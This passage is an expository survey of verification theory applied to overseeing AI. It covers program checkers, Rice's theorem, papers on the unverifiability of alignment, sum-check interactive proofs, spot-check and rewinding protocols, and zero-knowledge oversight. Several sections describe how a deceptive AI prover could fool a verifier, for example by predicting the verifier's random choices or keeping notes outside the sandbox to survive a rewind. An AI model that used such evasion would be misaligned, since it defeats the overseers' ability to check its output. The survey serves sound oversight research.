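The fraction in brackets falls to zero as n grows, so it eventually drops below any constant c, but it falls very slowly. With logarithms to base 2, it is about 0.66 for 2¹⁰⁰ variables and 0.13 for 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from OpenAI's parameters that the algorithm tries every assignment on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. No computer could store a larger input, so the algorithm doesn't make the problem any faster to solve for a host with 100 guests.

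The algorithm also applies only to 3-SAT and its variants with longer clauses. According to Computational Complexity, the best method for the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through n cities, still takes roughly 2ⁿ steps. P versus NP also remains open. Earlier that month OpenAI had released solutions to 372 open problems, but according to Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026), none of them brought that question closer to an answer. The refutation does weaken the first of Gasarch's reasons, because for decades nobody had found an algorithm fast enough to refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis either, even though one existed.

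A smaller task gap does not make the check less reliable. Even if P equaled NP, 420 lookups would still catch every wrong guest list. The size of the gap affects soundness only in schemes that rely on some problem being too hard for the generator, as many cryptographic schemes do.

Both new algorithms also count solutions, so they can show that a puzzle has none. A complete record of such a run would be a certificate of this, and for very large puzzles it would be shorter than exponential. It would still be far too long to count as a short certificate, and reading it would take about as much work as rerunning the algorithm.

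### A random test for matrix products

The gap between computing and checking is widely believed but unproved for 3-SAT, while for matrix multiplication it has now been proved. A square matrix is a table of numbers with n rows and n columns. The schoolbook method finds each entry of the product AB by multiplying a row of A by a column of B, number by number, and adding up the results. That takes n multiplications for each of the n² entries, or n³ in all, which is 10¹² when n is 10,000.

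In the late 1970s, Rūsiņš Freivalds found a much cheaper way to check the result. Suppose a program returns a matrix C and claims that it equals AB. The verifier does the following:

1. Choose a column r of n random digits, each 0 or 1 with equal probability.
2. Multiply B by r, and then multiply A by the result.
3. Multiply C by r, and compare the two answers.

Multiplying a matrix by a single column takes only n² multiplications, so one trial takes 3n², and the verifier never computes AB. If C is correct, the two answers always agree.

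If C is wrong, then D = AB − C has a nonzero entry, say in row i and column j. The trial misses the error only if D times r is zero in every row, including row i. Once every digit of r except the jth is fixed, the total for row i is a fixed number plus either zero or the nonzero entry, depending on the jth digit. At most one of these two totals can be zero, so the trial misses the error with probability at most 1/2.

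For example, let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the program returns a matrix C with 51 in place of 50. If r is (0, 1), the verifier finds that A(Br) is (22, 50) but Cr is (22, 51), and rejects C. If r is (1, 0), both are (19, 43), and the verifier misses the error. Two of the four possible choices of r expose the error.

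Twenty independent trials miss an error with probability at most 1 in 2²⁰, which is less than one in a million. For n = 10,000, they take about 6 × 10⁹ multiplications, less than a hundredth of the schoolbook method's 10¹². A correct product always passes, so it is over a million times as likely to pass as a wrong one.

This guarantee holds however capable the generator is, provided it cannot predict r. If it could predict that r would be (1, 0), it could change anything in the second column of C without being detected. Even if the verifier used twenty choices of r, a generator that could predict them all could hide many errors in a matrix with 10,000 columns. The verifier therefore has to choose each r after it receives C.

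### The 9/4 exponent

Freivalds' test is much faster than multiplying by the schoolbook method, but there are faster ways to multiply than that method. Volker Strassen found one in 1969 that takes about n^2.81 operations, and decades of further work lowered the exponent to about 2.37. Many researchers expected that it could reach 2. If it had, computing a very large product would have taken almost as few operations as checking it.

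On November 24, 2026, OpenAI released a proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4, as reported by Maier (2026) in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. In October, the company had published a method that reaches 9/4, which Shpilka (2026) wrote out as an explicit algorithm in *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*. The November paper proves that no method can do better. It assumes that a faster method exists. Applying that method repeatedly would compress certain networks that test whether the words in a list are all different, until they were smaller than a separate theorem allows.

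For every n of at least 2, the paper gives a minimum of n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions for computing the product, however many additions are used. Freivalds' test checks the product with a fixed multiple of n² operations. The ratio of computing work to checking work therefore grows without limit, though only as the fourth root of n.

For n = 10,000, any program needs at least 5 × 10⁸ multiplications to compute the product, which is fewer than twenty trials take. But the verifier can do better by drawing each entry of r from a million different numbers instead of two. At most one of the million values can then hide an error, so a single trial is wrong at most once in a million times. That trial takes 3 × 10⁸ multiplications, fewer than the minimum for computing the product.

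The theorem covers only methods that add, subtract, multiply and divide the entries. Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) points out that nobody has proved a similar minimum for Boolean circuits, which work on the individual bits of the numbers.

### Program checkers

In 1989 Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan gave a general definition that covers Freivalds' test. A *program checker* receives a program, an input and the program's answer. It may run the program on other inputs as well, and it must meet two conditions:

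- If the program is correct on every input, the checker accepts the answer with high probability.
- If the answer is wrong, the checker rejects it with high probability.

When the answer is right but the program is wrong on some other input, the checker may accept or reject. It therefore never has to establish that the program is correct on every input, which is usually much harder than checking one answer.

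A checker can use an untrusted program to help check that program's own answer. Suppose a program for 3-SAT answers only "yes" or "no", and it answers "yes" for the host's puzzle. The checker adds the condition that Ann comes and asks again. If the answer is "yes", Ann stays on the list, and if it is "no", she comes off. The checker keeps that decision and does the same for Bob, then for each remaining guest. After 100 questions it has a complete guest list, which it compares with the clauses. If the puzzle has no solution, no list will pass, whatever the program answers.

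Roxanne also got all her evidence from her fuel gauge, but she had nothing to check the readings against, whereas this checker has the clauses. The method fails when the program's answer is "no", because then there is no guest list to build. For some other problems, a checker can test a "no" by asking random questions, an idea also used in interactive proofs.

Blum and Kannan assumed that the program's answer to a question doesn't depend on what the checker asked before. An AI model that remembers earlier questions breaks that assumption, and some checkers then lose their guarantee. That is why Guan and colleagues' protocol restores the model's saved state between questions.

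A programmer could meet both conditions by writing a second program for the same task and comparing the two answers, but the second program might well contain the same mistakes as the first. To exclude this, Blum and Kannan added a "little-oh" rule. The ratio of the checker's running time to the program's must fall to zero as inputs grow, not counting the time the program takes to answer the checker's questions. A checker that obeys this rule against every correct program for a task doesn't have time to run such a program itself, so it has to do a different computation.

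Before November 2026, Freivalds' test was known to satisfy this rule only when compared with existing methods. The 9/4 theorem means that it does so when compared with every arithmetic method. The rule makes shared mistakes less likely, but they can still happen. For example, a programmer who misunderstood which matrices to multiply would give the wrong ones to both the program and the checker.

### Writing a program that halts

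In each of these examples, checking is easier than finding. In 2022, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth gave an example where the reverse is true. It is easy to write a program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops, such as one that prints "hello" and then ends. But no algorithm can correctly determine, for every possible program, whether it halts.

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can correctly determine, for every program, whether it halts. Suppose a program H could do this. We could then write a program D that runs H on D's own code, then runs forever if H predicts that D halts, and halts if H predicts that D runs forever. H is wrong about D in both cases, so H cannot exist.

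Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied that a verifier doesn't have to accept hard cases. Suppose a customer orders a pile of sand more than six inches tall, and the supplier, who could easily make one of twelve inches, delivers one of 6.0000001 inches. The customer doesn't need a precise instrument and can just ask for a taller pile. Similarly, the supplier might deliver a program that searches for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic and halts if it finds one. Whether this program halts depends on whether Peano arithmetic is consistent, and a customer who doesn't want to settle that question can ask for a simpler program.

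Wentworth answered that this works badly against an adversary. A supplier who wants to deceive the customer will search for a program that looks clear but is not. The danger is greatest when a claim covers every possible input, because the verifier has to rule out every exception and the adversary needs only one. Christiano expected that someone else could point out the trick, since a real security flaw is usually easy to confirm once described. Others in the discussion noted that finding and fixing flaws one at a time never establishes that none are left. Wentworth added that if there were flaws nobody could recognise even when shown them, people would rarely learn of any, so the lack of known examples is weak evidence that such flaws are rare.

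How much an adversary matters depends on whether the check is sound. Suppose a rule accepts a program only if it contains no loops and no part that calls itself. In an ordinary programming language, every program that passes will halt, even if an adversary wrote it. But if the check is a person's impression that a program obviously halts, an adversary can look for programs that give the wrong impression. Asking for clearer programs is then a sensible precaution, not the guarantee it is under the rule. Wentworth and Christiano's related disagreement about delegating research to AI mostly concerns checks that rely on such impressions.

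Vanessa Kosoy raised a different objection. Suppose a generator can always find a proof if there is one, and can otherwise report that there is none. A verifier could then ignore any proof it receives and run the generator itself, so the best way of verifying is never harder than this kind of generation. The argument is correct, but it is little help to a weak overseer, who would need as much computing power as the generator and would have to trust its code.

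Wentworth's generator does less than Kosoy's, because it produces one program that halts and doesn't determine whether other programs do. But producing the program usually also yields some reason to believe it halts, which can be passed to the verifier. For example, multiplying the primes 43 and 47 gives 2,021, a number with exactly two prime factors. When the primes are hundreds of digits long, nobody knows a fast way to confirm from the product alone that it has exactly two prime factors. But whoever multiplied the primes can supply them as a certificate, and the verifier then only has to multiply them and run a fast test that each is prime. Wentworth's example shows how hard checking can be when the verifier receives only the output.

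### Rice's theorem

Henry Rice showed in 1953 that many properties of programs besides halting are undecidable. A property is *semantic* if it depends only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs. Rice's theorem states that if some programs have a semantic property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has the property.

If, for example, a program is safe as long as it never outputs the word "launch", no algorithm can always tell safe programs from unsafe ones. Given any program, we can write a new one that runs the original without showing its output and outputs "launch" if the original ever finishes. The new program is safe exactly when the original runs forever, so an algorithm that could always identify safe programs would solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do.

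The theorem doesn't cover properties of the code itself, such as containing no loops or being under 100 lines. It also allows a verifier that sometimes gives no answer. The Linux operating system has one for eBPF programs, small pieces of code that users can load into its core. To stay sound, the verifier rejects any program that it can't show will finish. This makes it incomplete, because it also rejects some harmless programs, which their developers then have to rewrite.

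### Papers that infer limits on verifying AI

Several recent papers apply Rice's theorem and related results to AI alignment, the aim of making AI systems act as people intend. The most sweeping, *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026), argues that no algorithm can certify the safety of a general AI infallibly, completely and with reasonable resources, and that "there is no vantage point" from which anyone could certify such a system once and for all.

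The theorems behind this are about verifiers that must give the right answer for every system, but a developer usually wants a verdict on one. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that a verifier can in principle settle the safety of a single fixed, finite system by exhaustive search, though the search may be infeasible. The paper objects that a general AI will modify itself, and proves that no algorithm can predict for every system whether the next modification will preserve safety. But a developer could allow a new version to run only if it comes with a proof of safety that a fixed checker accepts. The paper discusses this option, known as *proof-carrying code*, and considers it a sacrifice because it limits how the system can change. The system would lose any improvement that it could not prove safe, and Löb's theorem suggests that it might lose many. A developer may still decide that the benefits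 outweigh this loss.

The paper also argues that a verifier weaker than the system it checks can always be fooled. The proof assumes that the verifier sees only how the system behaves on a limited set of inputs, then constructs a system that behaves well on those inputs and badly on all others. This is a real danger for anyone who relies on a fixed set of tests, as the Atari experiments with self-written tests showed. But the construction requires knowing the test inputs in advance, and one secret test outside the set would expose this system. A system that misbehaved on just one input would be much harder to catch with secret tests.

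The construction does not apply to a verifier that reads code or proofs, because a finite proof can cover infinitely many inputs. For example, if a program doubles whatever whole number it receives, one line of algebra shows that every output will be even. This counters Gumbau Mezquita's argument that any verifier that finishes in finite time can inspect only a limited part of a system's behaviour.

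The paper gives another argument against having one AI supervise another. It claims that to verify everything a general AI might do, a supervisor must be *Turing-complete*, meaning that it can carry out any computation given enough time and memory, and so must itself be a general AI that needs supervision. But nearly every programming language is Turing-complete, and a 500-line proof checker written in one of them is not a general AI. The theorem about endless chains of supervisors also assumes that each supervisor rewrites itself, which a proof checker doesn't have to do.

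Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, starts from a measure of information called *Kolmogorov complexity*, which for a string of digits is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. A very short program can print a million zeros, so their complexity is low, but a million random digits almost certainly have high complexity, because no program much shorter than the digits themselves can print them.

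Gregory Chaitin showed in the 1970s that a sound theory can prove that a string's complexity exceeds n only up to some limit on n. If a theory could prove "this string has complexity above n" for a huge n, a short program could search the theory's proofs until it found one and then print the string, so the string would have low complexity after all. Hasan applies this argument to statements of the form "this output complies with the policy, and its complexity is above n". A sound theory can prove none of these beyond some n. Hasan concludes that no fixed verifier can certify all the compliant outputs of high complexity.

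The conclusion doesn't follow. The theory cannot prove the combined statement because it cannot prove the part about complexity. It may still prove the part about the policy, which is all a verifier needs. For example, the policy might be "the output must begin with a 1". Half of all strings of any length comply, which satisfies the paper's assumption that compliant outputs are plentiful, and most of the long compliant strings have high complexity. A verifier can certify any compliant string by reading its first digit.

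Hasan recommends that each output carry its own proof of compliance. This is good advice, but it doesn't depend on the theorem, and it assumes that such proofs exist, which the conclusion denies.

For current AI, limits on computing time and memory are a more serious problem than undecidability, because a neural network that runs for a fixed number of steps is finite and so no undecidability theorem applies to it. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) collects the known results. Verifying even simple properties is NP-complete for a common kind of network, and it can take exponentially growing memory for one simplified version of the transformer, the design behind current language models. These results describe the hardest cases, and Großmann notes that they do not make every restricted system hard to verify. They do make it less likely that a general tool could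 certify any network.

Two earlier papers narrowed the argument from Rice's theorem. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, finds that the theorem cannot in general settle whether an algorithm could decide if a machine is, say, moral or contained, contrary to what Alfonseca and colleagues concluded in 2021. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, agree that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary AI model is aligned. But they point out that developers could build infinitely many provably aligned systems by combining parts that are already proven. They therefore want developers to design systems to be aligned, rather than try to establish alignment afterwards in systems built without it in mind.

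### Systems built to be checked

The proposal by Melo and colleagues relies on the difference between deciding every case and certifying a case that someone has built to be easy. The difference is often very large:

| Question | Deciding every case | Certifying a case built for checking |
|---|---|---|
| Does this program halt? | Impossible | The author uses no loops and no part that calls itself |
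| Does this program ever delete a file? | Impossible | The author writes it in a language with no command for deleting files |
| Does this number have exactly two prime factors? | Nobody knows a fast method | The author supplies the two primes |
| Does this neural network ever tell a car to go above 50? | Can take exponentially long | The developer adds a last step that lowers any higher number to 50 |

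In the last example, a verifier can read only the final step, which might be one line of code. The check would work equally well even if the network had a trillion parameters and drove better than any human. But the verifier must confirm that nothing bypasses that line or changes it later.

Such designs have drawbacks. A program without loops can do only a limited amount of work, and a car that can never go above 50 cannot speed up to avoid a collision. Whether developers can build highly capable AI systems from parts that are easy to check is an engineering question that theorems about arbitrary programs don't settle.

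The properties in the table can also all be stated exactly. A developer can cap a speed with one line of code but can't restrict an AI's legal opinions to correct ones in the same way, because nobody has defined a correct legal opinion in a form that a program could apply.

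## Interactive proofs: a weak checker questioning a far stronger prover

A solver that finds no workable guest list may have no short written proof that none exists. In the 1980s, computer scientists discovered that a conversation can sometimes convince a checker of a claim when a short written proof cannot. In an *interactive proof*, a verifier with limited computing time questions a *prover*, the field's usual name for a generator that argues for its own output. The verifier makes random choices during the exchange, then accepts or rejects the claim. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff and, independently, László Babai introduced the idea in 1985.

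The definition allows the prover to lie and to have unlimited computing power. An interactive proof is sound if even such a prover has at most a small probability of convincing the verifier of a false claim.

### The sum-check protocol

Most interactive proofs rely on the *sum-check protocol*, which Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan developed around 1990. It checks a claim about what a polynomial's values add up to when each variable can be 0 or 1. Take the polynomial

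f(a, b, c) = 2a³ + ac + bc

Its three variables can each be 0 or 1, which gives eight combinations, and its values at those combinations add up to 12. A verifier could add eight numbers without help, but the same steps also work for 100 variables, which have 2¹⁰⁰ combinations.

Both parties do their arithmetic modulo a prime p just over a billion, meaning that they keep only the remainder after dividing by p. If the prover claims that the sum is 12, an honest conversation goes as follows:

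1. The prover adds up f over all values of b and c, but leaves a as an unknown X. It sends the result, 8X³ + 2X + 1.
2. The verifier checks that this polynomial's values at 0 and 1, which are 1 and 11, add up to 12. It then picks a random number below p to put in place of a. Suppose it picks 5 (most such numbers would have nine digits). The polynomial's value at 5 is 1,011, so the prover must now show that f(5, b, c) adds up to 1,011 over the remaining four combinations.
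3. The prover adds up f(5, b, c) over c only and sends 505 + X. The values at 0 and 1 are 505 and 506, which add up to 1,011. The verifier picks 3 for b, where the value is 508.
4. The prover sends 250 + 8X. The values at 0 and 1 are 250 and 258, which add up to 508. The verifier picks 10 for c, where the value is 330.
5. The verifier works out f(5, 3, 10) from the formula. It gets 250 + 50 + 30 = 330, and accepts.

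Each round halves the number of terms in the sum, until there is a single value that the verifier can calculate alone.

Now suppose that the prover claims the sum is 13. It cannot begin with the true polynomial, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 12, so it has to send a different one. The table shows what might happen if the verifier makes the same random choices:

| Verifier's choice | Honest message | Its value there | False message | Its value there |
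|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 5 | 8X³ + 2X + 1 | 1,011 | 8X³ + 3X + 1 | 1,016 |
| b = 3 | 505 + X | 508 | 505 + 6X | 523 |
| c = 10 | 250 + 8X | 330 | 250 + 23X | 480 |

Each false message passes the check on its values at 0 and 1 but leaves the prover with another false claim to defend. The prover's final claim is that f(5, 3, 10) is 480, but the verifier calculates 330 and rejects.

The prover escapes detection only if a false polynomial agrees with the true one at the verifier's random point. Two different polynomials of degree 3 or less can agree at no more than three points, because their difference has at most three roots. The chance of escape in the first round is therefore at most 3/p. In each of the other two rounds, the polynomials are straight lines, which cross at most once, so the chance is at most 1/p. The total chance across the three rounds is at most 5/p, or about one in 200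 million, and a larger prime reduces it further. Extra computing power does not help the prover, because no false polynomial can agree with the true one at more points than these limits allow.

If the prover knew in advance that the verifier would pick 5, it could send 8X³ + 2X² − 9X + 6. The values at 0 and 1 are 6 and 7, which add up to 13, and the value at 5 is 1,011, which is correct. The prover could then answer truthfully for the rest of the conversation, and the verifier would accept a false sum. The outside elements in this check are the formula for f and random numbers that the prover cannot predict. The verifier can be a very simple program, since it only draws those numbers and does some arithmetic, but it must hide each number until the prover has sent its polynomial.

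### Proving that no guest list works

Sum-check can also settle the host's question. Write each guest as a variable that is 1 if the guest comes and 0 if not. The clause "Ann comes, or Bob comes, or Carl stays away" then becomes

1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)c

This equals 0 if Ann and Bob stay away and Carl comes, and 1 in every other case. Multiplying the expressions for all 420 clauses gives a polynomial that equals 1 for a guest list that satisfies every clause and 0 for any other list. Its sum over all 2¹⁰⁰ lists is therefore the number of lists that work. To show that there are none, the prover claims the sum is 0, and the two parties run sum-check for 100 rounds.

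The prime p has to be larger than 2¹⁰⁰ here, so that a nonzero count cannot be a multiple of p and look like 0. The prover sends at most 1,360 numbers, which the verifier can handle in well under a second. A false claim survives with probability at most 1,260/p, which is less than one in 10²⁷. The prover's task is much harder, and the protocol does not make it easier, because the prover still has to compute sums over up to 2⁹⁹ guest lists.

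Adi Shamir soon extended the method to every problem in *PSPACE*, the class of yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One such problem is whether the player to move can force a win from a given position in the board game Hex, on a board of any size. Theorists already knew that every problem with an interactive proof lies in PSPACE, so the class of problems with interactive proofs, IP, is the same as PSPACE, written IP = PSPACE.

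Under the theorem, a verifier limited to polynomial time can check a prover with unlimited computing power on any problem in PSPACE. This is strong evidence against the view that a verifier must be at least as capable as the generator. (Nobody has proved that P and PSPACE differ, and if they are equal, the verifier could solve these problems itself.) But every problem in PSPACE has an exact mathematical definition, and people who oversee AI often want to check claims that depend on judgment.

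### When the computation consults a person

Suppose an AI has drafted a contract, and checking it includes asking a lawyer whether particular passages are misleading. Theorists represent the lawyer as an *oracle*, which answers questions but whose workings nobody can inspect. An oracle can also represent a laboratory test or a web search.

Sum-check fails at its last step when f is a lawyer's answers instead of a formula. In that step, the verifier has to calculate f at a point such as (5, 3, 10). A formula has a value there, even though it makes no sense for Ann to equal 5. But if we write questions to the lawyer as strings of 0s and 1s, no question has 5 as its first digit and 3 as its second, so the lawyer can't supply the value the verifier needs.

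A polynomial exists that agrees with the lawyer's answers to every real question, and it has a value at (5, 3, 10). But calculating that value generally requires the lawyer's answer to every possible question, and there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible questions even if each is only 100 binary digits long. The verifier can't rely on the prover for the value, because the prover may be lying.

A theorem *relativises* if it still holds when every party can consult the same oracle, whatever that oracle is. IP = PSPACE does not relativise. Richard Chang and colleagues published a proof in 1994 that the equality fails with probability 1 for an oracle whose answers are random but fixed. Fortnow and Michael Sipser had already found in 1988 that, for some oracles, even some claims in coNP, the class that contains "no guest list works", have no interactive proof. Their result was one reason the power of sum-check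 came as a surprise.

In 2025, Geoffrey Irving and Simon Marshall of the UK AI Security Institute turned this into a rule of thumb that a result about interactive proofs must relativise to be relevant to AI safety. They reason that overseers can question people but cannot write a person down as a formula. The rule is loose, partly because nobody has exactly defined "non-relativising", and Irving allows that someone may find a useful application that breaks it. That would be good news, since non-relativising methods are often stronger. The rule also applies only when the verifier is something like a human. When an exact mathematical check is available, other methods work, and some researchers have trained models to prove their own answers interactively in such cases.

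Irving also doesn't think relativising is enough. Giving both parties the same oracle represents human intuition and its limits, but a machine may have intuitions that no human shares, and these need a separate oracle.

### Computations in which every answer matters

*Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* (Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, 2024) proves that no protocol can efficiently verify every computation that consults an oracle. For some computations of t steps, the verifier must make a number of oracle queries proportional to t, roughly as many as running the whole computation would take. This holds even if the verifier and prover can exchange messages over many rounds, and the verifier can run for far more than t steps as long as it limits its oracle queries. It also holds if the protocol only has to withstand provers with limited computing power.

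For example, suppose the computation asks the lawyer whether each of a contract's 1,000 passages is misleading, then reports whether the number of misleading passages is even or odd. The true answer is "odd", but a dishonest prover wants the verifier to accept "even". It runs the honest prover's program but reverses the lawyer's answer for one randomly chosen passage. The program then sends exactly the messages it would have sent if the lawyer had given the reversed answer, in which case "even" would have been correct.

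A verifier that asks the lawyer about 100 passages has a 90% chance of missing the altered one. When it misses, everything it has seen fits an honest proof. A complete protocol has to accept honest proofs, so it will usually accept this one too. To be reasonably sure of catching the lie, the verifier has to ask about most of the 1,000 passages.

The theorem applies to protocols that would work for every computation. It leaves open whether a verifier can do better when a computation is less sensitive to single answers.

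### Spot checks on robust computations

*How to Avoid Debate* (Liyan Chen, Yael Kalai and Zoe Xi, ICML 2026) gives protocols for computations of this kind. The "debate" in the title is an older approach to the problem that adds a second, competing prover. A computation is *ε-robust* if its output stays the same whenever up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. Suppose the question is whether more than half of the 1,000 passages are clear, and the lawyer considers 700 of them clear. Reversing the result would require changing at least 200 answers, so the computation tolerates 199 changes, and ε is about 0.2.

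The verifier can now rely on spot checks. The prover fixes a list of all the questions the computation asks the lawyer, with the answers. The verifier picks entries at random and puts those questions to the lawyer. If the output is wrong but follows correctly from the list, at least a fifth of the listed answers must be false, so each check has at least a one in five chance of finding a false answer. The probability that 62 checks all miss is then below one in a million. The number of checks needed depends on ε, not on the length of the list, so 62 would also be enough for a billion passages.

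Spot checks alone are not enough. The verifier must also establish that the output follows from the list, without redoing the computation. The list makes this possible because its answers take the lawyer's place. The remaining computation is an ordinary one that consults nobody, so methods based on polynomials work again.

The prover must also fix the list before it learns which entries the verifier will check. One of the paper's protocols enforces this with short checksums, and another with a cryptographic hash, a digital fingerprint that makes it impractical to change the list afterwards. With the hash, the verifier's work is roughly proportional to the length of the input plus 1/ε, but the protocol is sound only against provers that cannot break the cryptography.

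The protocol with checksums is sound against any prover, but it takes more work. Suppose a computation requires a million questions to the lawyer, has an ε of 0.1 and needs 100 sequential steps. Leaving out smaller factors, the verifier does about ten million steps of arithmetic, which may still be worthwhile because arithmetic costs far less than a lawyer's time. If later questions depend on earlier answers, as they do in most real investigations, both the arithmetic and the number of questions to the lawyer grow with the number of layers of dependence.

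*How to Avoid Debate* also covers oracles that are low-degree polynomials. The verifier then needs only one question, because two different low-degree polynomials disagree at almost every point, so a single random point will nearly always expose a false one. The paper notes that any database can be turned into such a polynomial. This doesn't work when the oracle is a person, and even with a database, someone the verifier trusts has to supply the polynomial's value at the random point.

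### Rewinding the model

Guan and colleagues found a cheaper way to hold the prover to its list: the verifier runs the AI model on its own machine and restores it to a saved state between questions. Their protocol works as follows:

1. The model carries out the computation and prepares a record of it, including the oracle's answers. It encodes the record so that anyone can detect a false version by reading a few entries. It does not send the record.
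2. The verifier saves the model's state.
3. The verifier asks for one entry of the record, restores the saved state, asks for another entry, and so on.
4. From these entries, the verifier checks that the claimed output follows from the recorded answers. It also recovers a random sample of the questions to the oracle, asks the oracle those questions itself and compares the answers.

A model in a given state gives one fixed answer to each question, provided that the saved state includes any random numbers the model uses. Its possible answers therefore amount to a finished document, even if the model never wrote one. A model that remembered earlier questions could instead make up each answer to fit its previous ones. Police prevent this by questioning two suspects in separate rooms, and a verifier can prevent it with a single model by rewinding the model to the same saved state before each question.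 Guan and colleagues prove that the two methods can verify the same problems.

The main theorem concerns an ε-robust computation with S basic steps. The verifier first reads a full description of the computation, which takes time roughly proportional to S, and can reuse this work for every later input. For each input, it then takes time roughly proportional to the length of the input and output plus 1/ε, and asks the oracle a number of questions proportional to 1/ε. The honest prover needs little more than a fixed multiple of the time the computation itself takes. A cheating prover, however much computing power it has, passes a single run with probability at most 1/3 and passes 26 independent runs with probability below one in a trillion.

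| Protocol | Questions to the oracle grow with | Sound against |
|---|---|---|
| *How to Avoid Debate*, with checksums | 1/ε × layers of dependence | Any prover |
| *How to Avoid Debate*, with a hash | 1/ε | Provers that cannot break the cryptography |
| Guan and colleagues | 1/ε | Any prover that the verifier can fully rewind |

Another advantage of rewinding over cryptography is that a model on the verifier's machine gets only one attempt, which the verifier sees. In the proof systems that blockchains use, a cheating prover can try millions of proofs in private until one passes, so those systems need a very large margin of safety. Partly for this reason, the prover in one test ran about twice as fast as the prover in a leading cryptographic system.

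### The experiment with handwritten digits

Guan and colleagues tested their protocol on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digit images. The oracle was a program that guesses the digit in an image from six of its pixels and is right 59.4% of the time. The computation ran this program on many random sets of six pixels from one image and reported whether more than half of the guesses were, for instance, a 7. The researchers used 50 images and varied the number of guesses from 2⁸ (256) to 2²⁶ (about 67 million).

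The verifier asked the oracle a median of about 76 questions. The median stayed between 74 and 80 at every size because ε stayed close to 0.3. At the largest size, the verifier asked 80 questions, while a direct calculation needs 67 million.

The saving in time was smaller. The verifier was slower than a direct calculation until the number of guesses reached about seven million, and at the largest size it took about an eighth as long. The prover took about 60 times as long as a direct calculation. These comparisons put the protocol at a disadvantage because the researchers had stored the oracle's answers in advance, so looking one up took almost no time. With a human or a large AI model as the oracle, the number of questions would matter far more.

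The experiment shows that the protocol runs and what resources it needs, but this task did not need a prover. As Guan and colleagues point out, the verifier could have estimated the majority on its own by asking the oracle about a similar number of random samples. A prover becomes useful when the computation uses the answers in a more complicated way or chooses later questions based on earlier answers. The researchers also picked images for which ε was at least 1/8 at the smallest size. Their prover was an ordinary program that followed the protocol, so the experiment did not test the verifier against a deceptive AI.

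### Memory that survives the rewind

The guarantee fails if the model can save information anywhere the verifier doesn't rewind. Suppose the model can write to a log file on another machine. It records every question there and reads the file after each rewind. By the fifth question it has a record of the previous four and can invent an entry that fits them, just as it could if the verifier had never rewound it.

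An AI agent that can browse the web, send messages or use online accounts has many places to leave such notes. The theorem holds for any difference in computing power between prover and verifier, but only while the model is isolated, and a more capable model is more likely to find a way around that isolation. A verifier that uses this protocol therefore depends on ordinary computer security as well as mathematics. It also has to copy the model's state before every question, a step the theorem does not count but that takes time with a large model.

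### Is human judgment robust?

*How to Avoid Debate* argues that robustness is a natural assumption when the oracle is a person. People make mistakes, so a result that depends on all their answers being right would not mean much. If a task is not robust, overseers may be able to make it so, for example by rephrasing questions or taking the majority view of several people. The paper leaves open which realistic tasks are robust.

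One of its own examples, checking a long contract in which every passage has to be correct, suggests that many will not. If all 1,000 passages are correct, changing a single answer reverses the overall verdict, so the computation isn't robust at all. Asking nine lawyers about each passage makes the judgment on that passage more reliable, but changing five of the 9,000 answers can still reverse the overall verdict. However many lawyers answer, the computation tolerates changes to fewer than one answer in 2,000. A verifier would then need thousands of spot checks, more than the number of passages in the contract.

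The overseer could ask a less strict question, such as whether fewer than a tenth of the passages are faulty. The answer is robust whenever the true share is well above or below a tenth. But a contract with one disastrous clause would pass, and in law, medicine or computer security, a single fault is often what an overseer most wants to find.

Robustness protects the result against false answers that a prover slips into the list, but not against the consistent errors that people tend to make. If the lawyer misjudges the same kind of passage every time, the protocol won't correct the mistake, because it treats the lawyer's answers as the specification and verifies only what the computation would report if the lawyer answered all of its questions. So the prover can be far more capable than the lawyer at the task as a whole, but the lawyer must still be able to judge each separate question.

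The theorems also assume that an oracle's answer never depends on earlier questions, but lawyers get tired, change their minds and are influenced by what they have just read.

In the theorems, the honest prover can consult the oracle as often as the computation requires. If the oracle is a person, this would use up the labour that the protocol is supposed to save, so an AI would have to predict most of the person's answers. If its predictions were right 99% of the time, it would fail at least one of 76 spot checks 53% of the time, even when its final output was correct. The verifier could allow a few mismatches, as long as the share it allows stays well below ε, but it would then need more checks to reach the same confidence.

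### Signed answers and confidential data

Another approach does not require robustness. Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026), in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, looked for ways to check an AI's output without revealing the data behind it. For example, an employer may need to know that an AI correctly judged an employee fit to work at heights, but should not see the employee's medical records. A proof is *zero-knowledge* if the verifier learns nothing from it except that the claim is true.

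Chiesa and colleagues prove that some computations that consult an oracle have no such proof, even if the verifier is allowed to run much longer than the computation itself. They illustrate the reason with a drug company that claims to have a molecule that passes every laboratory test but wants to keep its structure secret. The verifier can't ask the laboratory about the molecule without naming its structure, but if it never asks, the company could have invented the results. The result also holds for protocols with two competing provers.

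They then show that digital signatures remove the obstacle. If the laboratory signs each result with a secret key, anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The verifier can then establish that a result came from the laboratory without asking about the molecule. Checking a signature is an ordinary computation, so established methods can prove that valid signatures exist without showing them. These proofs are quick to verify and rely on a standard cryptographic assumption about hash functions.

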